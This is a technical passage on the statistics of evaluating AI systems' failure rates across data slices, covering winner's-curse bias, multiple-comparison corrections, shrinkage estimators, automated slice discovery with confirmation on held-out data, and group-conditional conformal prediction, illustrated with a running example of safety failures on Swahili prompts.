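In experiments that compare treatments, *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in estimating the selected treatment's own effect from the error in estimating the best treatment's effect. The same distinction applies to finding the worst slice. Suppose slice A truly fails at 10% and slice B at 8%, but the test shows 9% for A and 13% for B. The test then picks B as the worst slice, and the 13% overstates B's true rate by 5 points. It overstates the true worst-slice rate, which is A's 10%, by only 3 points. The two errors differ by 2 points because the test picked the wrong slice, and B's true rate is 2 points below A's.

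The bias shrinks when one slice is far worse than the rest. If the true rates in the running example are close to the observed ones, long Swahili prompts will nearly always have the worst observed rate, and the winner's curse adds less than a tenth of a point. With flat priors on both rates, the probability that long Swahili prompts are worse than short ones is roughly 98%. The main problem for this slice is therefore the small sample.

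### Testing whether a gap is real

The observed gap between the best and worst slices is biased in the same way. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in every language. With ten languages and 100 cases in each, the gap between the best and worst observed rates averaged 9.2 percentage points, and with 400 cases in each it was still 4.6. Any ranking based on such data puts some language last, even if the system performs equally well in all of them.

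The bootstrap, a common way to get an interval for a complicated statistic, doesn't work for this gap. It draws new samples from the existing data and recalculates the statistic each time. In the simulations, its 95% intervals contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time. They never contained a true gap of zero, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. Evaluators shuffle the "safe" and "unsafe" labels among all the slices, keeping each slice the same size, and recalculate the gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows what gap to expect if every slice were equally safe. In the running example, the shuffled gap averages a little over 2 points and the observed gap is 19.5, so the slices clearly differ. If the test contains families of related prompts, evaluators should shuffle whole families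 together.

### Correcting the worst slice's result

The most reliable remedy is to retest the slice on fresh cases. In the example with 20 equally safe slices, the new cases will fail 5% of the time on average, because their results played no part in selecting the slice. Evaluators should report the new result separately. If they pooled 100 new cases with the original 100, the combined failure rate would average 7.2%, because pooling would remove only half the bias.

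Several slices with high observed failure rates are worth retesting. When one slice truly fails at 10% and 19 others at 5%, the 10% slice has one of the five highest observed rates about 87% of the time, but the single highest only about half the time. The sample-size formulas used for the original test also give the number of fresh cases needed for the retest.

Without new data, evaluators can widen the intervals to allow for the number of slices. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by that number. With 20 slices, each gets a 99.75% interval, and the chance that any of the 20 is wrong stays at about 5% or less. Here is what this does to the result of 10 failures in 50:

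| Slices compared | Confidence level for each slice | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 11% to 33% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 10% to 37% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 8% to 41% |
| 320 | 99.98% | 7% to 47% |

The intervals widen slowly as the number of comparisons grows, so counting every comparison loses fairly little precision. The count has to include slices that the evaluators examined but left out of the report.

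A selection-corrected estimate is meant to remove the bias itself. To apply León and Anderson's method to slices, evaluators resample the test data many times and pick the worst slice each time, which may not be the same one. They record how far that slice's rate in the resampled data exceeds its rate in the original data. The average excess estimates the bias, and they subtract it from the reported rate. The full method makes a further adjustment and gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from selecting the slice.

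The imitation has to use the complete original list of candidates and rank them by the same statistic that the evaluators will report. In clinical trials, just two patient measurements with four cut-off points each produce up to 136 subgroups, so the list grows quickly.

No correction is best in every situation. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected result had the least bias when the true differences were large. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting did best. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to pick the winner and the other to estimate its result, then swaps the parts and averages the two estimates. Bias corrections make an estimate more variable, so a corrected rate still needs an interval.

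### Borrowing strength from other slices

Evaluators can also make a small slice's estimate more precise by using results from other slices, which statisticians call borrowing strength. The simplest version adds imaginary cases. Suppose that similar slices typically fail at 5%, and the evaluators give this expectation, or prior, the weight of 40 cases with two failures. The 10 failures in 50 then become 12 in 90, or 13.3%. The adjustment pulls the estimate towards the typical rate, so its usual name is shrinkage. It matters less as real cases accumulate:

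| Observed failures | Direct estimate | With the 40 imaginary cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 3 of 45, or 6.7% |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 12 of 90, or 13.3% |
| 100 of 500 | 20% | 102 of 540, or 18.9% |

Shrinkage also offsets part of the winner's curse, because it moves extreme results furthest. In the example with 20 equally safe slices, it lowers the worst slice's average estimated rate from 9.4% to about 8%.

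An approach called empirical Bayes estimates the weight from how much the rates vary across slices, so the figure of 40 cases doesn't have to be a guess. The typical rate gets a large weight if the slices' rates vary no more than chance would produce, and a small weight if they differ widely.

A separate prediction for each slice is a better target than one typical rate for all slices. In the running example, short English prompts fail 0.5% of the time. The failure rate is 1.5 percentage points higher for long English prompts and 7.5 points higher for short Swahili prompts. If the two effects add up, long Swahili prompts should fail 0.5 + 1.5 + 7.5 = 9.5% of the time. An estimate for that slice would then lie between 9.5% and the observed 20%.

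*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. Its regression has a term for each property, such as age or sex, and another for each exact combination of properties. A penalty keeps the terms small unless the data support larger ones. With no penalty, the method returns the direct estimates, and with a very large penalty it gives every group the same rate. The method sets a penalty between these extremes by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and checks it on the rest.

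*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar structure as a prior. Each group's rate is the sum of a shared effect, an effect for each property and an effect for each combination of properties, all normally distributed. SureMap sets the sizes of these effects with a formula that estimates its own error from the data, so it doesn't need to hold out any cases. It can also use summary results from other customers of the same AI model.

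Both methods assume that individual results vary by the same amount in every group, which is a poor assumption for safety tests. Results vary much more at a failure rate of 20% than at 0.5%. In the running example, averaging this variation over all four slices would give the long Swahili rate a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 5.7. The method would then treat that slice's 20% as far more precise than it is and shrink it too little.

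### Adding a grader's labels

The most recent method also uses cheap labels from a grader. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, September 2026) starts from prediction-powered inference, which takes the grader's average over all responses and corrects it with a random sample that people have labelled.

Suppose again that a grader flags 98 of 488 long Swahili responses, or 20.1%. This time, people label a random 100 of the 488 and find 24 unsafe, while the grader flagged only 17 of the same 100. The grader is 7 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 20.1 + 7 = 27.1%. A more general form is

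estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1, this gives the same 27.1%. With λ = 0, it ignores the grader and gives 24%. Kawano and colleagues choose λ from the data, so that a poor grader gets little weight. In their tests with weak predictions, fixing λ at 1 raised the typical error from 0.082 to about 0.105, while choosing λ from the data did no worse than using human or verified labels alone.

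They then smooth the corrected estimates across slices:

smoothed rate = γ × slice's estimate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² measures how much true rates vary around the predictions, and d is the sampling variance of the slice's own estimate. For the original 50 long Swahili prompts, the standard error of 5.7 points gives d = 32. If σ is 5 points, γ is 25/57, or 0.44. With the additive prediction of 9.5%, the smoothed rate is 14.1%.

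The table compares the three methods with direct estimates, which use only each group's own labels:

| Method | Main assumptions | Test data | Error compared with direct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured regression | A few properties explain most differences, and all groups are equally noisy | Samples of 5,000 hospital admissions, in 32 groups | Much lower, especially in groups of 25 or fewer; intervals up to 20% narrower |
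| SureMap | Normally distributed effects, and equal noise | Medical, census and speech-recognition data | About half on a typical census task when it used data from other tasks |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | A random sample, useful predictions and normally distributed effects | One model's accuracy on 34 types of task; user ratings of chatbots in 63 groups | Fell from 0.082 to 0.059 on the tasks, and from 2.5 to 1.5 points on the 100-point ratings |

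In the test on 34 types of task, pulling the slices' estimates towards a common average reduced the error very little. Most of the gain came from good predictors, such as how often earlier models had answered the same questions correctly, and from grouping related tasks. Evaluators who have no useful information beyond their results should therefore expect a smaller gain.

The random sample is essential. When Kawano and colleagues labeled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, the estimates stayed biased no matter how many labels they added. Evaluators who mostly label responses that drew complaints will have the same problem.

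None of these studies measured rare safety failures, so the gains may not carry over to them. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing could help even more with rare outcomes, but they didn't test this. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time on average across the 34 types of task, but coverage for the most unusual slice could be much lower.

### When shrinkage hides a dangerous slice

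For a safety test, the obvious worry is that shrinkage will make a truly dangerous slice look acceptable. A prior worth 40 cases at 5% assumes that fewer than one slice in 500 fails more than 20% of the time. If long Swahili prompts are that rare exception, the assumption is wrong exactly where it does the most harm. With 50 cases per slice, the typical errors (root mean square) are:

| True failure rate | Error of the direct estimate | Error after shrinkage |
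|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 20% | 5.7 points | 7.4 points |

Shrinkage nearly halves the error for an ordinary slice but increases it for the dangerous one, which it estimates at 13.3% on average. Since most slices are ordinary, the average error over all slices still falls. Reporting only this average can make a method look better even when it is worse for the slice that matters most.

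Khodak and colleagues, who developed SureMap, warn that it is biased towards showing less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. They say it is extremely important to examine confidence intervals as well. Herlihy and colleagues saw their own method move the highest error rates in speech-recognition data, those for Black men, towards the average.

The estimate also depends on how the model combines the effects of language and length. Adding them in percentage points predicted a failure rate of 9.5% for long Swahili prompts, so shrinkage would lower the observed 20%. If the effects instead multiply the odds of failure, the prediction is 26%, and shrinkage would raise the observed rate. Four slices give no basis for choosing between the two assumptions.

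Shrinkage is still useful despite these objections, because direct estimates from small slices produce false alarms, and a team that investigates every one has less time for real problems. The sensible practice is to show the direct and smoothed estimates side by side, with intervals for both, and to treat a large difference as a reason to collect new data. With 500 new prompts, the prior worth 40 cases moves a rate of 20% by only about one point. Until those data are available, a low smoothed estimate alone shouldn't count as evidence that a slice is safe.

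### Bounding many overlapping groups at once

The Bonferroni correction gives wider bounds than necessary when slices overlap. "Swahili prompts", "long prompts" and "long Swahili prompts" share many of the same cases, so the errors in their estimates tend to be correlated, but the correction allows for each one separately. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the overlap to get tighter bounds.

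Their audit resamples the test data many times. In each resample, it compares each group's rate with its original rate, scales the differences by group size so that tiny groups don't dominate, and records the largest scaled difference. The 95th percentile of these largest differences sets the margin for all the groups. Because the margin is based on the largest difference across groups, the bounds hold for every group at once, including the one that looks worst.

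In one example, the audit checks a prediction method that is right 90% of the time on average. The input is a single number between 0 and 5, and the groups are the 1,275 overlapping ranges whose endpoints are multiples of 0.1. With 95% confidence, the method is right at least 80.2% of the time in every range of width 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every range of width 2. The error rate in some range of width 1 could therefore be nearly double the 10% average. Evaluators could audit a chatbot in the same way, with prompt length as the input and a bound on the failure rate for prompts between any two lengths.

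The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In simulations that aimed for 90% confidence, all the bounds held simultaneously 81% to 87% of the time with 100 to 400 cases, and 88% to 91% with 1,600. The bounds also become very loose for groups that make up less than a chosen share of the data (1% in these examples).

Cherian and Candès control errors differently when certifying a group as safe than when flagging it as a problem. A false certificate can leave people exposed to harm, so they limit the chance of issuing even one. Because a false flag usually leads only to extra investigation, for flags they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong.

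The usual procedure for this, Benjamini–Hochberg, starts with a p-value for each slice, the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if the slice just met the limit. Evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own threshold. With four slices and a false discovery rate of 10%, the thresholds are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1, in that order. Evaluators find the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and flag that slice and all those before it. In the running example with a 2% limit, both Swahili slices have p-values below 0.001 and both English ones are above 0.5, so the procedure flags only the Swahili slices.

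Cherian and Candès applied this to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They had data on 6,781 people and formed groups by race, sex and age (the paper gives the number of groups as both 48 and 58). They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were labeled high-risk, was more than 5 points above average. Earlier work had found such a disparity for African-American defendants. They traced it mainly to younger African-American defendants, and their audit also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25. The audit could detect this age pattern because they had used age to form the groups. Its bounds and flags apply only to the groups they formed.

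## Searching for failing slices nobody listed

Often nobody has recorded the property that separates a system's failures from its successes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures in medical imaging don't always correspond to the information developers have about each image. Researchers in that field call this hidden stratification. A label such as "collapsed lung" covers several subtypes, and a good score for the label hides a bad score for one of them.

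The standard example is from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). They tested a model on a public collection of chest X-rays, where its AUROC for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was 87%. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as with or without a drain. AUROC was 94% with a drain and 77% without, so the model had apparently learned to recognize the treatment as well as the disease. Cases without a drain were only 20% of the total, but they matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless.

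A longer list can reveal some hidden subtypes. For example, testing a hip fracture model on a radiologist's list of subtypes showed that its recall was 98% overall but only 90% for subtle fractures. But a list can't include subtypes its author hasn't thought of, and new treatments make old lists incomplete.

Reading through a model's errors can reveal failing slices nobody listed, but it can mislead a reader who ignores the successes. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) checked a commercial X-ray model for hidden stratification. Several of them worked for the company that sold it. The model did well on most types of tube and catheter, but all ten of the poorly placed breathing tubes it missed were in patients with a second device in the oesophagus or stomach. The team suggested that this device might confuse the model. However, patients with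 a breathing tube commonly have a feeding tube too. If 80% of them do, there is an 11% chance that all ten missed cases would have one even if it had no effect on the model.

### How a slice search works

Slice discovery methods automate part of this work. A full search has four steps:

1. Represent each case as a vector, usually an embedding, so that similar cases have similar vectors.
2. Group cases that are close together and often fail.
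3. Describe each group in words, such as "Swahili prompts written in slang".
4. Test the description on new cases.

Even a crude version of this search can work. Oakden-Rayner's team applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the chest X-ray model's internal features. Only 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the same procedure did not produce useful clusters.

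The best-known early methods differ mainly in how they form groups. As Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *CB-SLICE*, George (2020) reduced a model's embeddings to two dimensions and clustered the cases within each class, and Spotlight (2021) looked for dense regions where the model did badly. Domino (2022) placed images and text in the same space, so it could also retrieve a phrase close to each group.

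In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) measured how often such methods work by building 1,235 tests in which a model did badly on a known slice of photographs, X-rays or brain recordings. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Since it missed nearly two-thirds of the known slices, an empty search is poor evidence that a model has no weak slices. *The Spotlight* (2021) acknowledges that its method can show that a systematic error exists but can't prove that there are none.

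### Searches on language models

Language models' errors cluster in at least some tasks. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three simple text filters caught 51.7% of a small model's errors in one kind of compiler code. A single filter, which looked for three operators that don't exist, caught 35%.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of human labels to find a slice's members. A person marks a few cases as inside or outside the slice. A classifier learns from these marks, then selects the cases where its predictions are least certain for the person to mark next. The researchers tried this on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B as vectors. For a slice called "disagree", the best classifier recognized members with 85.8% accuracy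 after 250 labels, 2% of those available. Choosing uncertain cases gave higher accuracy with fewer labels than choosing at random. Slices about identity, such as "female", were easier to learn than slices based on reactions, such as "sad".

The 85.8% is plain accuracy, which is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state what share of comments belongs to the slice. People had also defined these slices in advance, so the experiment shows how to find the rest of a slice that someone already suspects, but not that the method can discover an unknown one.

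*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes new test questions instead of sorting an existing set. It starts from five benchmarks on knowledge, reasoning and coding, then alternates between questions on new topics and close variants of earlier questions. A language model writes each question and uses web search and Python to determine the correct answer.

ProbeLLM groups single failures into recurring failure modes by embedding each failed question together with a description of the error, then clustering the embeddings. A language model describes each cluster from a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge. Each edge case comes with the most similar question that the tested model got right, which helps keep the description from being too broad.

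The researchers tested 12 models, all now old, with 100 new questions per benchmark. For four of the models, they compared the clusters with those from the existing benchmarks:

| Tested model | Clusters, existing benchmarks | Average size | Clusters, ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
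| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |

Llama answered 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions incorrectly, depending on the benchmark. The range was 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR, two earlier automated methods. ProbeLLM left 37% of its cases outside any cluster, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR.

These error rates come from questions chosen to provoke errors, so they don't estimate how often models fail in real use. The number of clusters also depends on which model writes the questions. ProbeLLM found 6 clusters for Gemini 2.5 Flash when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 11 when Llama 3.3 did. Llama is the weaker writer, so some of the extra failures may come from faulty questions. In the ProbeLLM paper's human check, about 6% of the reference answers were wrong.

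ProbeLLM's bigger limitation for safety evaluators is that it requires questions with a definite correct answer. Its developers suggest extending it to open-ended responses, but the results would then depend much more on the grader. A cluster of 13 failures also doesn't show how often the model fails, because calculating that rate requires counting its successes on similar questions.

### Why a convincing group can be wrong

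A group can look coherent and still suggest a false conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. The researchers then tested the descriptions on new photographs, and counted one as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on matching images. They had enough matching images to test 136 descriptions:

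| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors (baseline) | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than the baseline. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions from the two algorithms. This is probably because the algorithms pick out failures. A group might contain 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza, most of which the detector gets wrong, even though it gets most other photographs of broccoli on pizza right.

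People also describe the same group differently. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. So an algorithm's group may have no obvious meaning to the person who has to act on it.

The problem remains when a language model writes the descriptions. Konforti and colleagues point out that such a description comes from a separate model, so it may not reflect why the tested model failed. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label groups of text on which one language model did better than another. Claude checked its labels in a second round, but Tjuatja and Neubig still had to rewrite or discard some by hand.

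*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts by generating descriptions of a vision model's possible weaknesses. It then scores how strongly each object fits each description, and keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit gets stronger. On slices defined by experts, 73% of its top ten matches were right, compared with 63% for the best alternative. The benchmark replaced all errors outside those slices with correct answers, which makes the search easier than a real one.

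A search also can't find differences that the vectors don't encode. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that training teaches a network to ignore differences such as sharpness and noise, so its embeddings may lack the irregularities that cause failures. They grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each contained. A classifier's AUROC varied more across these groups than across random groups of the same size, sometimes nearly twice as much. This shows that the classifier's performance varies with image detail, but not that embeddings would have missed the difference.

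The same thing can happen with text. An embedding that mostly encodes topic will place a formal request and its slang version close together, so no clustering of those vectors will reveal that slang causes failures. A search is therefore worth repeating with a different representation. *FailureScope* (2026) represented each of 1,253 tasks by which of 18 models failed it, and found that this organized the failures better than the text of the tasks did.

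### Discovering on one half and confirming on the other

The winner's curse affects slice searches too. Suppose evaluators have tested 1,000 short Swahili prompts and 8% failed. They set aside a random half, and an algorithm sorts the other 500 prompts into 25 groups of 20. Even if every prompt had the same 8% chance of failing, there would be a 37% chance that at least one group had five or more failures, a rate of 25% or higher. The chance is higher if the algorithm uses the failures to draw the groups, because it then searches far more than 25 possible groups.

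*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the problem, calls it double dipping when researchers use the same data to pick a question and to answer it. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) reports that genetics researchers who cluster cells and then test for differences between the clusters can get false positives even when the clusters are spurious.

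The remedy is to write down the descriptions and test them on the half that played no part in the search. Here, people who can't see the results mark which of the remaining 500 prompts fit each description:

| Description | Discovery half | Confirmation half |
|---|---|---|
| Written in slang | 7 of 20 (35%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Mentions a relative | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| Mentions mobile money | 5 of 20 (25%) | 3 of 40 (8%) |

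Only the slang result is confirmed, with a p-value below 0.001. The other two rates are close to the 8% average, although each group would have looked significant in a naive test on the discovery half (p = 0.018). The evaluators have to correct for only three comparisons, not for everything the algorithm tried. They should report the confirmed rate of 20% (interval 13% to 29%), not the original 35%.

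Splitting the data can fail if the algorithm sorts the new cases, so evaluators should mark prompts by the slice's description instead. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) points out that assigning held-out cases to clusters can use the data under test a second time. For example, ProbeLLM's vectors include the error, so sorting new cases by those vectors would group the failures together again. Paraphrases and translations of one request should also stay in the same half, or the confirmation test will partly reuse the cases that led to the discovery.

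*SubROC* (2025) automates the confirmation step for classifiers. It compares each slice found in the first part of the data with 1,000 random subsets of the second part that have the same size and mix of classes. It then applies a stricter variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that remains valid when slices overlap. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) similarly treats discovery methods in failure audits of language models as sources of candidates, as long as the evaluators validate them separately.

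Splitting the prompts makes small slices hard to confirm. If slang made up 2% of the prompts, the confirmation half would contain about ten slang prompts. Even if slang prompts failed at just the average rate, two or more of those ten would fail 19% of the time. The evaluators would then need to collect new slang prompts, preferably from real traffic, since writers who know that slang is under suspicion may produce harder prompts than users do.

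### Complaints, incident reports and usage logs

People who have already run into a failure can suggest slices that no algorithm would find, but the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of failures. Of 100,000 messages to the assistant in the running example, about 250 short English ones and 2,400 short Swahili ones lead to failures. If English speakers report 10% of the failures they meet and Swahili speakers report 1%, perhaps because the complaint form is in English, the company receives about 25 complaints from English speakers and 24 from Swahili speakers. Misuse produces even fewer complaints, because people who ask for help with fraud don't complain when they get it.

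Incident reports tend to cover severe and visible events, so they can miss small harms spread over many users. Usage logs include people who never complain, but they don't mark which responses failed. Williams and colleagues measured about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models, against a fixed list of categories. Such an analysis could miss a new kind of failure until someone added a category for it. Logs also underrepresent people who gave up on the assistant because it served them badly.

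Evaluators have to decide which reports describe the same problem, and there may be several reasonable answers. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), which groups recorded failures automatically, notes that different clustering methods can give different categories for the same data. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) assigns two incidents to the same failure mode if one concrete safeguard would detect or prevent both. By that rule, a complaint about fraud advice and one about weapons advice, both in Swahili slang, belong together if a single filter trained on slang would catch both.

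A team that receives a dozen complaints about how its model handles slang still has to test the model on a fresh random sample of slang prompts from its logs to confirm that it fails on that slice.

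## Guarantees that hold within slices

When retesting confirms that a slice fails too often, conformal prediction can reduce some kinds of error. It adjusts how cautious a system's outputs are until the error rate stays within a chosen limit. It works with any model that scores each possible answer, however good or bad the model is.

### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a team uses a classifier to sort reports of harm into four topics: fraud, weapons, self-harm and privacy. The team wants a short list of topics that includes the right one at least 90% of the time. The standard version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

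1. Collect calibration cases, which are reports with a known topic that the classifier did not see in training. Here there are 99.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the prediction was poor. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right topic.
3. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, this is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85.
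4. For each new report, list every topic whose score would be at most 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 15%.

If the classifier gives a new report 60% for fraud, 25% for privacy, 10% for self-harm and 5% for weapons, the list contains fraud and privacy. If it gives fraud 97%, the list contains only fraud.

Coverage is the share of cases whose list, or prediction set, contains the right answer. The new report's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, and at 90 of those ranks it is no higher than the threshold, so coverage is at least 90%. This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent random draws from one source meet this condition.

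Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds for any model and any score, but a poor model or score produces long lists. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage of any one threshold will usually be between 83% and 95%.

### Why 90% overall can mean 72% for some

The guarantee is marginal, so coverage can vary between groups. If coverage is 92% in a group that makes up 90% of cases and 72% in the remaining 10%, the overall figure is

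0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%

The smaller group's error rate is 28%, almost three times the permitted 10%. By the limit derived at the start, it could reach 100% if everyone else had full coverage.

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every individual input, but no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that vary continuously, such as sensor readings. A method with this guarantee under every possible distribution would have to include each possible answer, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. It would be no more informative than listing all the answers nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

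The reason is that an exact input almost never appears in the calibration data. In a tiny region around one input, the right answer could be completely different from the answers nearby. The calibration data would almost certainly look the same with or without that region, so a method that has to be right there must allow for any answer. The region could be anywhere, so the method must do this everywhere, even when the right answer actually varies smoothly across inputs. Text prompts aren't continuous, but most long prompts occur only once, which causes the same problem in practice.

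### A separate threshold for each group

A guarantee is possible for groups that appear many times in the calibration data. The simplest approach, Mondrian conformal prediction, splits the calibration cases by group and calculates a separate threshold for each group. Every group then has at least 90% coverage, as long as the evaluators chose the groups without looking at the calibration results.

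Each slice needs at least ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 calibration cases, which is 9 for α = 0.10, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the only valid set contains every possible answer. Twelve slices at α = 0.01 need at least 1,188 labelled cases.

The result can still be unreliable when a group has the minimum number of cases. With nine cases, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores, and one in 20 calibration samples of this size will give a threshold that covers less than 72% of the group.

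Evaluators can also limit how many harmful messages a guard classifier misses, using an extension called conformal risk control. They take n harmful messages and choose a threshold for which

(missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 harmful Swahili messages and a 5% limit, the classifier may miss at most nine. A threshold set on English and Swahili messages together would limit only the average miss rate. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) describes the same problem in software that outlines polyps in medical images. Risk control limits the average share of a polyp that the software misses, but that share is very high in some images and close to zero in others. Separate thresholds for groups of similar images made the results more even.

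### Groups that overlap

Mondrian prediction requires each case to belong to exactly one group, but a long Swahili prompt belongs to both "long" and "Swahili". Making a separate group for every combination of properties soon leaves too few cases in each. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids this by giving each group its own adjustment. A prompt's threshold combines the adjustments for all the groups it belongs to. The method fits these adjustments with quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the scores. It includes the new case in the fit by trying out possible scores for it, which makes the guarantee valid in small samples.

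For every listed group G, coverage is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of G)

With five groups and 999 calibration cases, coverage for a group that makes up 10% of the data is between 90% and 95%. A randomized version achieves exactly 90%. The guarantee applies only to the groups that evaluators list. If they list long prompts and Swahili prompts but not the combination, coverage for long Swahili prompts is not guaranteed.

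### Filtering a language model's claims

Researchers have adapted the method to chatbots, which write free text rather than choose from a short list, by using it to remove doubtful statements. One model splits an answer into separate claims, a scoring method rates confidence in each, and a filter deletes those that score below a threshold. Calibration sets the threshold so that the remaining text meets a standard, such as "no false claims", with a stated probability.

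Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested this on short biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, wrote about 8,516 people with Wikipedia articles. The target was at most three false claims per biography. With a single threshold for everyone, the filter missed the target more often for obscure people than for famous ones. When the threshold depended on how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia article, the filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, and it met the target at every level of popularity. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also reports better reliability in subgroups when the threshold depends on features of the prompt.

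Filtering can remove much of an answer. In a test on medical questions, a filter with a 90% chance of leaving no unsupported claims kept only 24% of the claims. Combining several confidence scores raised the share kept to 39%. Cherian and colleagues therefore also let the probability vary between answers, so that the filter keeps at least 70% of the claims in most answers and gives the probability that no unsupported claims remain. It kept nearly all of an answer about the shingles vaccine, with a stated 63% chance that the result contained no unsupported claims. The stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates.

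In both tests, a language model labeled which claims were true, so the guarantee holds only relative to those labels. As with any grader, the model's labels need to be checked against human labels in each slice.

### An audit of Alzheimer's predictions

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) audits forecasts for people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. The forecasts predict brain and memory measurements one, two and four years after a first visit. Conformal prediction adds a band around each forecast, and a visit counts as covered only if all of its measurements fall inside their bands. The audit used two forecasting models and two sets of patients, one of 400 people and one of 658. For nearly every attribute, the researchers named the group at highest risk before looking at its coverage.

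These are some of the results for one forecasting model in the smaller set of patients, with a 90% target. The figure after each coverage rate is the band's width relative to an overall band calibrated on more data:

| Group | One overall threshold | Separate thresholds | Combined repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90.6%, 1.1× | 92.4%, 1.0× | 91.0%, 1.0× |
| Non-White patients | 95.1%, 1.1× | 81.5%, 0.8× | 95.1%, 1.0× |
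| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 89.1%, 1.1× | 70.9%, 1.0× | 90.9%, 1.2× |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 86.7%, 1.1× | 55.6%, 0.8× | 91.1%, 1.6× |
| More severe dementia | 82.5%, 1.0× | 77.5%, 1.0× | 90.0%, 2.1× |

Separate thresholds often made small groups worse off, although they were meant to protect them. When a group had too few calibration cases, Zhong and colleagues used its highest score as the threshold, since an infinitely wide band would be useless to a doctor. Coverage for a group with n calibration cases is then n/(n + 1), which is only 80% with four cases.

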